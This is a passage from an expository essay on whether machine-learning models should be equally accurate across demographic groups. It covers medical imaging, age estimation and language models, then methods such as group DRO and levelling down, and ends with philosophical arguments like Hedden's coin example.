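| **False alarms** | 18 | 383 |
| **Accuracy** | 91% | 61% |
| **Accuracy if the program called every heart normal** | 92% | 39% |

In A14, the model missed about 85% of the enlarged hearts. Its accuracy was still 91%, because the missed cases made up only 7% of the images. A program that detected nothing would have had slightly higher accuracy. In A5, the model found nearly every case by labelling almost everyone ill. It was therefore far more likely to detect an enlarged heart in A5, even though its accuracy was lowest in that group.

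The contrast arises partly because the algorithm grouped images by the model's predictions as well as by their content. A5 consists mainly of images that the model classified as positive. Any such group will have high sensitivity and low specificity, and its accuracy will be close to the precision of its positive predictions.

AUROC helps to check this. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it does not depend on the threshold or on how common the disease is. Only A5's AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. The tests therefore give little evidence that the model was worse at telling ill from healthy patients in the other groups, although it often scored ill patients below the threshold of 0.5.

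One of the 15 groups did differ demographically, with an unusually large share of men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy for this group was 89%, but its sensitivity was 10%, with a margin of error of 10 points because few of these patients had the condition. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that a doctor read such patients' X-rays without relying on the model, which seems sensible even if the true sensitivity is 20%.

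### Results by age and sex on public X-ray collections

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compared patients by age and sex but did not report plain accuracy. For each group, they reported sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, along with F1 and AUPRC, which put more weight on finding the positive cases. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, which is low if either is low. AUPRC summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall. They also reported the balanced error rate, which is 100% minus balanced accuracy, so random guessing gives 50%.

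They trained the same type of neural network on three public collections, two American and one Spanish, and averaged its results over six labels. Five were conditions such as pneumonia and lung cancer, and the sixth was "no finding". The table shows the balanced error rates.

| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 32.4% | 25.4% | 26.4% |
| **Men** | 22.5% | 16.5% | 23.0% |
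| **Under 40** | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.0% |
| **40 to 64** | 17.8% | 19.1% | 24.4% |
| **65 and over** | 36.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |

For patients under 40, the models did little better than guessing. Rafferty and Rajan attribute the differences between groups to how many patients of each kind were in the data, but this can be only part of the explanation. Under-40s made up only 6% of PadChest, which fits, but women made up 53% and still had a higher error rate than men. In ChestX-ray14, under-40s made up 32% of the data, nearly three times the share of the oldest group, and the model did just as badly on both.

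The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Averaging over six labels gives a rare condition as much weight as a common one, and PadChest had only 48 images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), about five of which would have been in the test set. The figures by sex are also inconsistent with the overall ones. On ChestX-ray14, the same network had a specificity of 68% for women and 78% for men, but 88% overall, when the overall figure should lie between the two. Error rates were higher for women and for under-40s in all three collections, which is better evidence of a gap than any single figure.

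Wrong labels affect both studies. Bissoto and colleagues' dataset is built on CheXpert, and software extracted CheXpert's labels from radiologists' written reports. The software sometimes read "no evidence of pneumonia" as pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 CheXpert images, 20 for each label. One agreed with 49% of the labels and the other with 50%. For cardiomegaly, they agreed with 50% and 65%. Because the sample contained equal numbers for each label, these percentages do not estimate the error rate of the whole collection, but they are low enough to cast doubt on any comparison of sensitivity between groups.

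### From an estimated age to a yes or no

Age-estimation software estimates a person's age from an image of their face. A website or shop that needs to check whether people are old enough sets a threshold and lets in everyone whose estimated age reaches it. A three-year error doesn't change the decision for a 40-year-old, but it can for a 15-year-old.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports the results of an Australian government-funded test of such software. This table covers six systems at a threshold of 16. The company left out two others because they did consistently badly at this threshold.

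| True age | Tests | Let in | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 13** | 1,438 | 25% | 75% |
| **13** | 1,245 | 38% | 62% |
| **14** | 1,329 | 59% | 41% |
| **15** | 374 | 73% | 27% |
| **16** | 770 | 86% | 86% |
| **17** | 901 | 91% | 91% |
| **18** | 1,987 | 98% | 98% |
| **19** | 2,084 | 94% | 94% |
| **20** | 1,174 | 96% | 96% |
| **21 and over** | 1,321 | 99% | 99% |

The systems let in almost three quarters of the 15-year-olds. Random error alone cannot explain this. If the software overestimated ages no more often than it underestimated them, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed. The systems must have tended to overestimate the ages of young teenagers. (The company's written summary gives lower rejection rates for 16- and 17-year-olds than its table does, and the figures here are from the table.)

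Accuracy is 82% across all the tests, but 63% for people aged 14 to 17. A tester could raise the overall figure well above 90% by recruiting more adults, without changing the software. Differences in age mix can also produce an accuracy gap between demographic groups. Suppose 15-year-olds make up half of one group and a tenth of another, and everyone else is at least 21. With the error rates in the table, accuracy would be 63% in the first group and 91% in the second, even though the software is equally accurate for people of the same age in both groups.

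Services can reduce the number of children they let in by adding a buffer. A site for adults might accept anyone who appears to be 21 or over, refuse anyone who appears to be under 15, and ask the rest for an identity document. An evaluator should then report how many people in each group have to show one, because this burden may also be unequal. The Age Check Certification Scheme notes that Indigenous Australians, recent migrants and young people are less likely to have official identity documents. A document check could therefore exclude them altogether.

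### Age-estimation results by skin tone, sex and region

The Australian trial compared accuracy across skin tones mainly by mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is too high or too low. The error was 2.55 years for people with Fitzpatrick skin types I and II, 2.60 for types III and IV, and 3.01 for types V and VI. The company divided each figure by the average of the three and accepted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, by analogy with the four-fifths rule in American employment law. The highest ratio was 1.11, so the company concluded there was no significant evidence of systemic disparity.

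This test is too lenient to support that conclusion. The average error for the darkest skin types was 18% larger than for the lightest. The mean absolute error also ignores the direction of the mistakes. If software overestimates everyone's age by three years in one group and underestimates it by three years in another, both groups have the same mean absolute error, but the software will let in children from the first group and lock out adults from the second.

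In the same document, the company also reports that it observed more false positives for users with darker skin. It gives two conflicting sets of accuracy figures by skin type and does not explain how it calculated them. In both sets, accuracy was higher for types V and VI than for types III and IV, even though mean error was also higher for types V and VI.

The main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial states that the systems performed broadly consistently across demographic groups, including Indigenous people, but its section on age estimation calls the samples for such subgroups inadequate. The Guardian later analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The software is therefore more likely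 to wrongly place them above or below an age limit.

NIST's continuing test of age-estimation software reports two kinds of error separately for each algorithm (NIST, 2026). The false positive rate is the share of people younger than an age threshold whom the software estimates to be at or above it. The false negative rate is the share of people older than the threshold whom the software estimates to be below it. NIST publishes false positive rates for 16-year-olds and false negative rates for 25-year-olds at a range of thresholds, and breaks the results down by sex and by six regions of birth, including West Africa and East Asia.

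NIST also summarises the differences between regions with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when every region has the same error rate, however high, so a buyer also needs the error rates themselves.

NIST also measures a looser form of accuracy, the share of people whose estimated age is within a certain number of years of their real age. In NIST's first test, in 2014, the best algorithm was within five years for 67% of people and had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years, according to NIST. By February 2026, the lowest mean error for South Asian women and girls was 2.5 years (Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*).

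In the May 2026 results, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly judged 6.0% of females and 12.8% of males to be too young, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. These were the lowest and second-lowest false negative rates in the test so far. The lower rate for females does not prove that the algorithm judges their ages more accurately, because software that overestimated their ages would also turn away fewer women, while letting in more girls. In the Challenge 25 test, where a person has to look at least 25 to pass, the lowest false positive rate for any algorithm was 1.7%, with a margin of error of 1 point.

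### Groups and correct answers in language models

With a language model, the text itself may indicate the user's group. A user might write in Nigerian English, ask a question in Swahili, or mention being a 70-year-old woman. A tester can therefore ask the model the same questions for every group and change only the wording or the description of the user, which is hard to do with faces. The class mix is then the same for all groups and cannot cause an accuracy gap.

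Asking the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. In this invented example, a tester puts 1,000 factual questions to a model in standard English and again in a dialect:

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in standard English** | 780 | 70 |
| **Wrong in standard English** | 30 | 120 |

Accuracy is 85% in standard English and 81% in the dialect. Only the 100 questions with different results in the two versions contribute to the 4-point gap. The gap has a margin of error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 points if each version used a separate set of 1,000 questions. But speakers of a dialect may also ask about different things, so the test measures the effect of the wording rather than how well the model serves them overall. With translated questions, a bad translation can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

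Accuracy parity requires a model to be correct equally often for each group, but the correct answer can differ between groups. The legal age for buying alcohol depends on the user's country, and the right advice about a medicine may depend on whether the user is pregnant. The tester therefore needs separate answer keys for any question whose correct answer depends on the description of the user.

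When answers are open-ended, the tester also has to decide what counts as correct. The tester can restrict the model to multiple choice, compare its answer with a reference, or have people or another model grade it against a list of requirements. A grader that wrongly rejects more correct answers in the dialect than in standard English will create a gap by itself, as wrong labels can. The tester must also decide whether to count a refusal as an error. Some requests, such as those for advice on a family quarrel, may have no correct answer, and the tester can then only compare how well the replies meet stated requirements.

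### Predicting survey answers

Abeliuk and colleagues (2025) could apply accuracy parity directly to a language model that predicts how people answered a survey, because the correct answers are on record. They grouped the people whose answers the model predicted, rather than the model's users.

Besides opinions on abortion, these now outdated models predicted votes in the 2020 American and 2021 Chilean presidential elections. GPT-4 was right for 85% of the Americans and 62% of the Chileans. Llama-13b, a smaller open model, was right for 88% and 69%. A random forest used as a baseline reached 92% and 90%, so the gaps are probably not due to Chilean votes being harder to predict. Abeliuk and colleagues attribute them to training data that came mostly from the United States. This is plausible, but the only change they made to the training data was to train one model further on Chilean surveys.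 That raised accuracy on the presidential vote by only 2 points and slightly lowered it on the other two questions.

To compare groups within each country, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a correct prediction when the others stay the same. In Chile, Llama-13b's odds of a correct prediction were about 21% lower for women than for men and 40% lower for people with little education than for the highly educated. If the model were right 65% of the time for men, it would be right about 59% of the time for otherwise identical women. The odds were about three times as high for people on the left or right as for people who stated no political identity.

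The difference between the sexes in Chile depended on religion. When the researchers included an interaction between sex and religion, neither being a woman nor being religious had a clear effect alone, but the odds for religious women were about 30% lower than for non-religious men. Separate comparisons by sex and religion would have found two moderate gaps and missed that religious women accounted for most of both.

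The American results are weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Abeliuk and colleagues describe a pronounced racial bias against non-white women, but the estimate was not significant at the 5% level. Adding their coefficients gives non-white women almost exactly the same odds as white men. They also describe left-wing women as negatively affected, but their regression shows that the model predicted this group unusually well.

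The study also measured how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the presidential votes, GPT-4 scored 0.84 in the United States and 0.86 in Chile, despite the 23-point gap in accuracy. This is possible because wrong predictions can cancel out. If a model assigns 15 of a candidate's voters to the opponent and 15 of the opponent's voters to the candidate, the predicted totals don't change. Such a model could be equally useful in both countries to a pollster who wants only the totals, but not to a campaign that wants to know how particular people will vote.

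### Where plain accuracy is informative

Plain accuracy works best for survey predictions about individuals and for factual questions with a fixed answer key, because errors there are usually equally bad in either direction, and a baseline or an identical set of questions can account for differences in difficulty. For open-ended answers, accuracy is only as meaningful as the grading, so testers should report how they graded the answers and how often the model refused, separately for each group.

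In age estimation, accuracy is informative for people of a single age, because they are all on the same side of the age threshold. NIST therefore reports false positives and false negatives at specific ages, along with the mean error in years. Accuracy is least useful for rare diseases, because a model can be over 90% accurate for a group and still miss most of its ill members. Medical researchers instead report sensitivity, specificity and AUROC for each group. The margin of error on sensitivity depends on the number of ill patients in the group, which can be small even when the group has thousands of images.

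## Ways of closing an accuracy gap and their costs

A developer who finds an accuracy gap can change the training data, the training procedure, or the rule that turns the model's scores into decisions. Any of these changes may help the worst-served group, but some can also close the gap by making the classifier worse for everyone else.

### Collecting more data

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) recommends repeatedly testing a model on held-out data, collecting more examples from the group with the lowest accuracy, and retraining. The resulting dataset need not match the population, because a group that is harder to learn may need more than its proportional share of examples. Collecting more examples reduces only the part of the gap due to variance, not the part due to noise.

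A developer who can't get new examples can generate artificial ones. Zietlow's team did this by blending pictures of similar faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". Averaged over 13 labels, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose only from 90.1% to 90.4%, and the lower of the two sexes' recall rates fell from 61.3% to 59.8%.

Real photographs are more useful, but the people in them may not have agreed to their use. IBM, for example, built its Diversity in Faces dataset from a million Flickr pictures without the subjects' consent. The photographers had published the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, but these licences cover copyright, and the person in a picture may not even know that it is online. IBM also added measurements of each face, and in 2020 Illinois residents sued the company under a state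 law that requires written consent before a business collects such measurements.

The loss of privacy can fall mainly on the people the dataset is supposed to help, because a developer who wants to improve accuracy for dark-skinned women needs pictures of them. Sony obtained consent from everyone in its 2025 benchmark, but that collection has about 1% as many images as IBM's. It is large enough for many tests but small for training.

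### Reweighting, penalties and separate thresholds

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. Loss is a measure of error that changes smoothly as the model changes, whereas accuracy changes in jumps. Every example normally counts equally in the average, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples has little influence.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually 1 divided by its group's share of the data. With 900 examples from one group and 100 from another, the weights are 1.11 and 10, so each group has the same total weight. This may reduce accuracy for the larger group. Reweighting does little for a large neural network that already fits every training example, because there is almost no loss left to weight.

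Another option is to add a penalty for the gap:

training objective = average loss + λ × (average loss in group A − average loss in group B)²

A larger λ puts more emphasis on equality. The penalty is zero whenever the two losses are equal, even if both are high.

A developer can also train a separate model for each group, though each model then learns from fewer examples. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that the groups also cannot overlap, so one set of models cannot treat both "women" and "Black people" as groups. They add that the system has to know each person's group when it makes a prediction, which the law may forbid.

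A developer can keep one model but use a different threshold for each group. Separate thresholds can equalise recall but are less useful for equalising accuracy. If the scores are correct probabilities in both groups, a threshold of 0.5 gives each group the highest accuracy those scores allow, so moving a threshold can close the gap only by lowering the better-served group's accuracy. Separate thresholds can raise accuracy for a group whose scores are wrong, for example consistently too low.

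### Training for the lowest accuracy

Minimax methods minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) proposed this as a fairness criterion for areas such as healthcare, where the quality of the service matters most. A common version for neural networks is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed into a practical training algorithm. Its objective is:

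minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) for the average loss in group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. One training step works as follows:

1. Calculate each group's loss on a small batch of examples.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η sets the speed of the change, and divide all the weights by their sum.
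3. Adjust θ slightly to reduce the weighted loss, the sum of q_g × L_g over all groups.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and η is 0.5. The second part of the step gives 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and 0.5 × e^0.3 = 0.675. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.45 and 0.55, so the second group counts more in the next adjustment of the model. Its weight keeps growing until its loss is no longer higher. Real training uses a much smaller η and many more steps.

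Diana and colleagues use a slower version that trains a complete model in every round, then picks one of these models at random for each prediction. By their formula, with four groups, about 6,900 rounds are enough to bring the worst group's error within 1 percentage point of the best possible. This guarantee requires finding the exact best model in every round, which no efficient method can do for classification error, so in practice the procedure is only a good heuristic.

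Group DRO can fail for the same reason as reweighting. When Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks on CelebA to tell blond from dark hair, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training pictures almost perfectly but classified only 41.1% of the worst group in the test set correctly. Group DRO worked once they stopped the networks from memorising the examples, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. The table shows test accuracy after they had tuned each method. In MultiNLI, a language task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

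| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 94.9% | 47.8% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| **Reweighting** | 92.9% | 83.3% | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| **Group DRO** | 92.9% | 88.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group by 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 2. Reweighting did nearly as well there but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, apparently because its fixed weights overemphasized a rare group. Group DRO adjusts the weights as the losses change.

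The CelebA groups combined sex with hair colour, so these figures do not measure an accuracy gap between men and women. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. Accuracy for blond men is the recall of the class "blond" among men, which makes the experiment better evidence about equalized odds than about accuracy parity.

Group DRO also raises a privacy concern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the method needs a group label for every training and validation example. The developer therefore has to hold this information about everyone in the training data, even though the finished model does not need it to make predictions.

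### When one group is harder to predict

Minimax training works badly if the worst-served group's loss cannot fall further. In the example above, suppose the second group's loss stays at 0.6 because the inputs contain too little information about its members. After 20 steps with unchanged losses, that group has 98% of the weight, and the model has almost stopped learning from the first group. The objective does not prevent this, because the first group's loss could rise from 0.2 to 0.6 without changing the maximum. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, can partly solve this by looking for the classifier with the highest overall accuracy among those that maximise the lowest group accuracy.

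Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, found a related problem in speech recognition, where the groups were languages. The usual loss for this task is higher for long recordings, and many of the Spanish recordings were long. Group DRO therefore gave Spanish a large weight, although the system recognised it better than most other languages. Their method compares batches of similar total length and divides each loss by the group's current weight plus a constant, so that a group with a large weight gains weight more slowly. With a constant of 0.1, the weights in the two-group example would settle at 0.2 and 0.8 instead of approaching 0 and 1. In tests on five sets of languages, the method reduced the error rate for the worst language in every set, by up to 47.1%.

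Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed comparing groups by excess loss, the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss the model could achieve for it. If two groups have losses of 0.20 and 0.60, and the lowest achievable losses are 0.05 and 0.55, their excess losses are 0.15 and 0.05. Training then gives more weight to the first group, which has more room to improve.

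The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so developers have to estimate it. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) estimated it for groups of patients who had undergone the same combination of medical tests. They trained several kinds of model on each group alone, measured the loss of the best kind on patients held back from training, and usually subtracted a margin for uncertainty. Their full method, which also shares information between groups, reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods.

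The estimate can also make poor service look unavoidable. If a hospital has few or badly measured records for a group, models trained on those records will do badly, and the group's lowest achievable loss will look high. Training will then treat the group as hard to predict when the problem is the records. Konti and colleagues' margin is larger for small groups, which reduces the risk from having few records but not from bad measurements.

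### How equality can make results worse

Suppose a classifier is right for 950 of 1,000 people in group A and 850 of 1,000 in group B. If the developer deliberately gives wrong answers to 100 of the 950, accuracy is 85% in both groups, which satisfies accuracy parity. This makes 100 people in group A worse off and nobody in group B better off, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down.

No developer would do this openly, but methods for reducing gaps can have a similar effect. Zietlow and colleagues tested seven existing methods on CelebA, comparing men and women. All seven lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex, by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. One of them added a penalty for unequal recall:

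| Average over 13 labels | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall, better-served sex** | 73.9% | 56.1% |
| **Recall, worse-served sex** | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| **Recall gap** | 12.5 points | 3.8 points |
| **Accuracy, better-served sex** | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| **Accuracy, worse-served sex** | 90.1% | 87.9% |
| **Accuracy gap** | 4.3 points | 6.6 points |

Recall fell for both sexes and the accuracy gap widened, but a report that gave only the recall gap would show a large improvement. Zietlow and colleagues explain that a large network makes almost no errors on its training data, so a penalty calculated there has almost no gap to correct. The gap appears on new pictures, and the penalty can reduce it by making the network worse overall. Two of the seven methods did raise the lower of the two recalls, one of them from 57.1% to 66.1%.

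Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested two widely used fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they trained classifiers on the Adult census data and required equal rates of positive predictions, equal true positive rates or equal true negative rates. Each time, the rate rose for the group with the lower rate and fell for the other. IBM's AI Fairness 360 produced the same pattern. This happens because the toolkits try to preserve overall accuracy, which falls least when they change the predictions the model is least sure of, and those occur in both groups. These cases are milder than Zietlow's because one group gained.

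None of those toolkit tests required equal accuracy, but Diana and colleagues tested equal error rates on the COMPAS data from Florida, with groups defined by race and by sex. On the training data, their minimax method gave error rates of 29.5% to 32.5%, while an algorithm that equalised the rates gave every group an error rate of 38% to 39%. The choice of algorithm probably explains part of that difference. By the paper's reasoning, a developer could instead take the minimax model and add errors for the better-served groups until all reached about 32.5%, but no group would then have a lower error rate than under the original minimax model.

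*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found the same problem with a method that sets thresholds to satisfy equalized odds. The method improved fairness, but every subgroup did worse. In one comparison, the loss was 5.7 percentage points for the whole population and 3.2 for the worst-off subgroup. Equalized odds limits a group whose scores separate the classes well to a combination of recall and false positive rate that the group with the least informative scores can also reach.

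*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) studied a system that Meta built under a legal settlement to show advertisements for opportunities more evenly across groups. The system reduced the measured differences but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The evidence concerns access to information rather than accuracy, but it comes from a product in use.

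Evaluators can detect levelling down by comparing each group's results before and after a change. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) condenses this comparison into one score. It ranks the groups from worst to best before the change, then counts how many improved in a row, starting from the worst. If the two worst of four groups improve and the third does not, the score is 2/4. If the worst group does not improve, the score is zero, even if the gap narrows.

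### Raising the minimum or closing the gap

Zietlow and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a classifier by its accuracy for the worst-served group rather than by the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar rule, a "minimum rate constraint", which sets a minimum recall, precision or other rate for every group. A developer may then reduce one group's performance only if necessary to improve another's. On the Adult data, applying the constraint raised the rate of positive predictions for women without lowering it for men. For the same degree of equality, the constraint typically lowers overall accuracy more than an ordinary parity requirement does, because the developer has to change more confident predictions.

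The case for a minimum level of accuracy is strongest where accuracy is valuable in itself. Missing more cancers in men does not help women with cancer. Diana and colleagues also give the example of software that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. Most of the families may be disadvantaged, so making predictions worse for one group does not take anything from the privileged.

The gap still matters when people compete for something scarce. Suppose 100 qualified applicants from each of two groups compete for 100 jobs. The employer's software rejects all unqualified applicants, and the employer draws lots among those the software accepts. If the software accepts 80 of the qualified applicants in each group, each group can expect 50 jobs. A new version accepts 95 in group A and 85 in group B. The lowest accuracy among qualified applicants has risen from 80% to 85%, but group B can now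 expect only about 47 jobs (100 × 85/180). Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down may be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage in such a competition.

A gap can also be evidence of neglect. The gap found in the Gender Shades audit led people to ask what caused it, and the companies' later versions showed that much of it was avoidable. If a regulator had set a minimum standard too low, people might not have asked. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that comparisons between groups are useful as warnings, but object to using equality as the target when choosing a model. They also suggest that a developer could temporarily lower accuracy for the largest group of customers, so that a product would not sell until it worked for everyone. That might put pressure on the company, but if it released the product anyway, its customers would suffer from the lower accuracy.

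Minimax training and accuracy parity sometimes lead to the same model. Suppose accuracy is 95% for group A and 85% for group B, and each point gained for B lowers A's accuracy by one point. Both then give 90% for each group. But if the best achievable accuracy for B is 88%, minimax training stops at 92% for A and 88% for B, while parity requires cutting A to 88%. The two aims coincide less often when there are more than two groups. Diana and colleagues observe that minimax solutions generally equalise the error of at least two groups, but other groups may have lower error.

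*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) combines the two aims. The method considers only models in which no group can do better without another doing worse, and chooses the one with the smallest gap or the best result on another fairness measure the developer prefers. In the last example, it would choose 92% and 88%. It would reject 88% for both groups, because group A could gain 4 points without lowering group B's accuracy.

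## Whether fairness requires equal accuracy

Closing an accuracy gap can require spending money, reducing privacy or making predictions less accurate for other people. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether unequal accuracy is unfair in itself. If it is, there is more reason to accept these drawbacks.

### The argument for equal accuracy

One argument for accuracy parity has two premises and a conclusion:

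1. Everyone whom a system serves or judges has an equal claim to a system that works for them.
2. Accuracy measures how well a system works for a group of people.
3. A system with unequal accuracy therefore satisfies equal claims unequally, which is unfair.

The argument fits the Gender Shades results well. A customer with dark skin has as much right to software that works as anyone else, and calling a woman a man is about as bad as the reverse. Each premise is harder to defend for other systems.

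The first premise could rest on the philosopher John Broome's principle that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Holm, also a philosopher, has used this principle to defend several criteria that require equal performance across groups. Castro (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that Broome's principle concerns individuals. It would give each person the same chance of an accurate prediction, while the criteria only make ratios equal across groups. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being right about each member of one group. In another group, it is certain to be right about half the members and has a 60% chance of being right about each of the others. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, but individuals' chances of an accurate prediction range from 60% to 100%.

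Equal accuracy across groups does not guarantee that every individual has the same chance of a correct prediction. This objection does not show that accuracy gaps are harmless, because a gap in expected accuracy means that some people have a lower chance of a correct prediction than others. But if fairness required equal chances for everyone, almost every classifier would be unfair, since some cases are harder to predict than others even within one group.

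In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) questions whether people have a claim to equal accuracy. She imagines a professor who knows that essay questions measure men's knowledge better and multiple-choice questions measure women's knowledge better. The professor sets an exam with 75% multiple-choice questions, so the grades are less reliable for men. Whether this is unfair to men depends on the kind of mistake. If the exam gives good grades to some men who know little, those men benefit. Well-prepared men lose because their grades no longer set them apart, but so do well-prepared women, provided that nobody reading the grades knows who is a man. Well-prepared students of both sexes would then be claiming a right to the best available test, and Hellman doubts that anyone has such a right.

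That reasoning works for grades because readers pool everyone with the same grade. It does not apply to a phone that fails to recognise its owner's face or dictation software that garbles its user's words. The user bears all the harm from these errors, so a group with more errors has a complaint that other groups do not share.

The second premise fails when some errors matter much more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, by the philosopher Will Fleisher, describes a city that has to decide which houses to clear of lead paint. Black homeowners there are more likely to have lead in their homes. Overlooking a contaminated house may poison a child, while treating a clean one costs little, so the city's system gives every house the highest risk score. Fleisher argues that nobody has a reasonable complaint. Yet if 60% of Black-owned houses and 20% of white-owned houses contain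 lead, the system is 60% accurate for Black homeowners and 20% accurate for white homeowners.

A defender of the argument could weight each error by the harm it does, as Berk and colleagues suggested for outcomes that are not equally desirable. The lead-paint system would then pass, since its errors do almost no harm. But this would require equal expected harm instead of equal accuracy, and an auditor could not check that without deciding how bad each kind of error is.

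### Coins in two rooms

The best-known argument against treating equal accuracy as necessary for fairness comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people who each receive a random biased coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm predicts that a person's coin will land heads whenever the label shows more than 0.5.

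Hedden works through a case with 20 people in each room, in which the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| **Coins that land heads** | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| **Correct predictions** | 9 + 7 = 16 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
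| **False negative rate** | 10% | 40% |
| **Precision of "heads"** | 75% | 60% |
| **Precision of "tails"** | 87.5% | 60% |

Accuracy differs by 20 points although the base rates are equal. The algorithm does not use room membership. It uses the only relevant fact about each person and makes the best possible predictions. It is less accurate in room B because the coins there are close to fair. With these labels, the only way to equalise accuracy is to give four more people in room A a wrong prediction.

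"Equal overall error rates" is one of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, and he attributes its appeal to the thought that it would be unfair for an algorithm to be less accurate for one group than for another. The coin case violates ten of the eleven criteria at once, including this one. The exception is calibration within groups, which requires that, among people in any group with a given risk score, the share who turn out positive equals the score. Hedden concludes that violating the other ten is not unfair and does not contribute even slightly to unfairness. Violations of some of them may still be evidence that something is wrong.

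Hedden also makes the argument without coins. He imagines a well-calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults from features that people acquired through an unjust history. If those people are randomly assigned to two rooms, accuracy may again differ between the rooms. The history is unjust, but the algorithm does not treat anyone worse because of their room.

However, the example is of limited use to an auditor because it assigns people to rooms at random. If 40 people with these coins are split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance that room A gets exactly the 20 people in the table is about 1 in 138 billion. With thousands of people in each room, the two accuracies would almost always be close. To refute a strict requirement of equal accuracy, the example only has to be possible, but a large gap between two large groups would be a good reason to doubt that the assignment was random.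 Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, affect people's features and behaviour and have been grounds for oppression.

### Whether the coin case applies to people

Eleonora Viganò and three colleagues replied to Hedden in *People are not coins*. Summarizing the paper, co-author Hertweck (2023) accepts that the coin case is valid but denies that it matters for most machine learning. We can toss one coin a thousand times and predict its next toss from its own record. A bank cannot observe an applicant repaying the same loan a thousand times, so it predicts from what similar people did. The coin case does not involve this second kind of prediction, so Hertweck considers it an open question whether such predictions must satisfy the usual criteria to be fair.

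Fleisher answers with a slightly different story, in which a factory produces coins in batches and every coin in a batch has the same bias. Someone labels each coin according to how other coins from its batch have landed, so the prediction now relies on data about other coins. We can add that society uses the results to distribute a scarce good it has decided to allocate by lottery. Accuracy could still differ between the rooms, and the procedure still seems fair.

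This repairs the example, but the reply by Viganò and colleagues points to a real difference. All the labels in the coin case are correct, so every wrong prediction is irreducible error, or what Chen and colleagues call noise. A developer who learns from other people's data may have too few examples from one group, or a model that fits the majority better. The coin case would be a closer match if the labels were reliable in room A and careless guesses in room B, and people in room B would then have grounds for complaint. Hedden's argument therefore shows that an accuracy gap due entirely to noise need not make a predictor unfair, but it doesn't cover gaps with other causes.

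In *Parity in predictive performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness*, Engelmann, Bernabeu and Storkey reject the view that a model is fair if and only if it performs about equally well for every group. Their main objection is that this view assumes all groups are equally difficult to predict, which they think is unlikely in practice.

An example with invented figures illustrates both parts of their claim. Suppose the best possible accuracy is 95% for group 1 and 80% for group 2.

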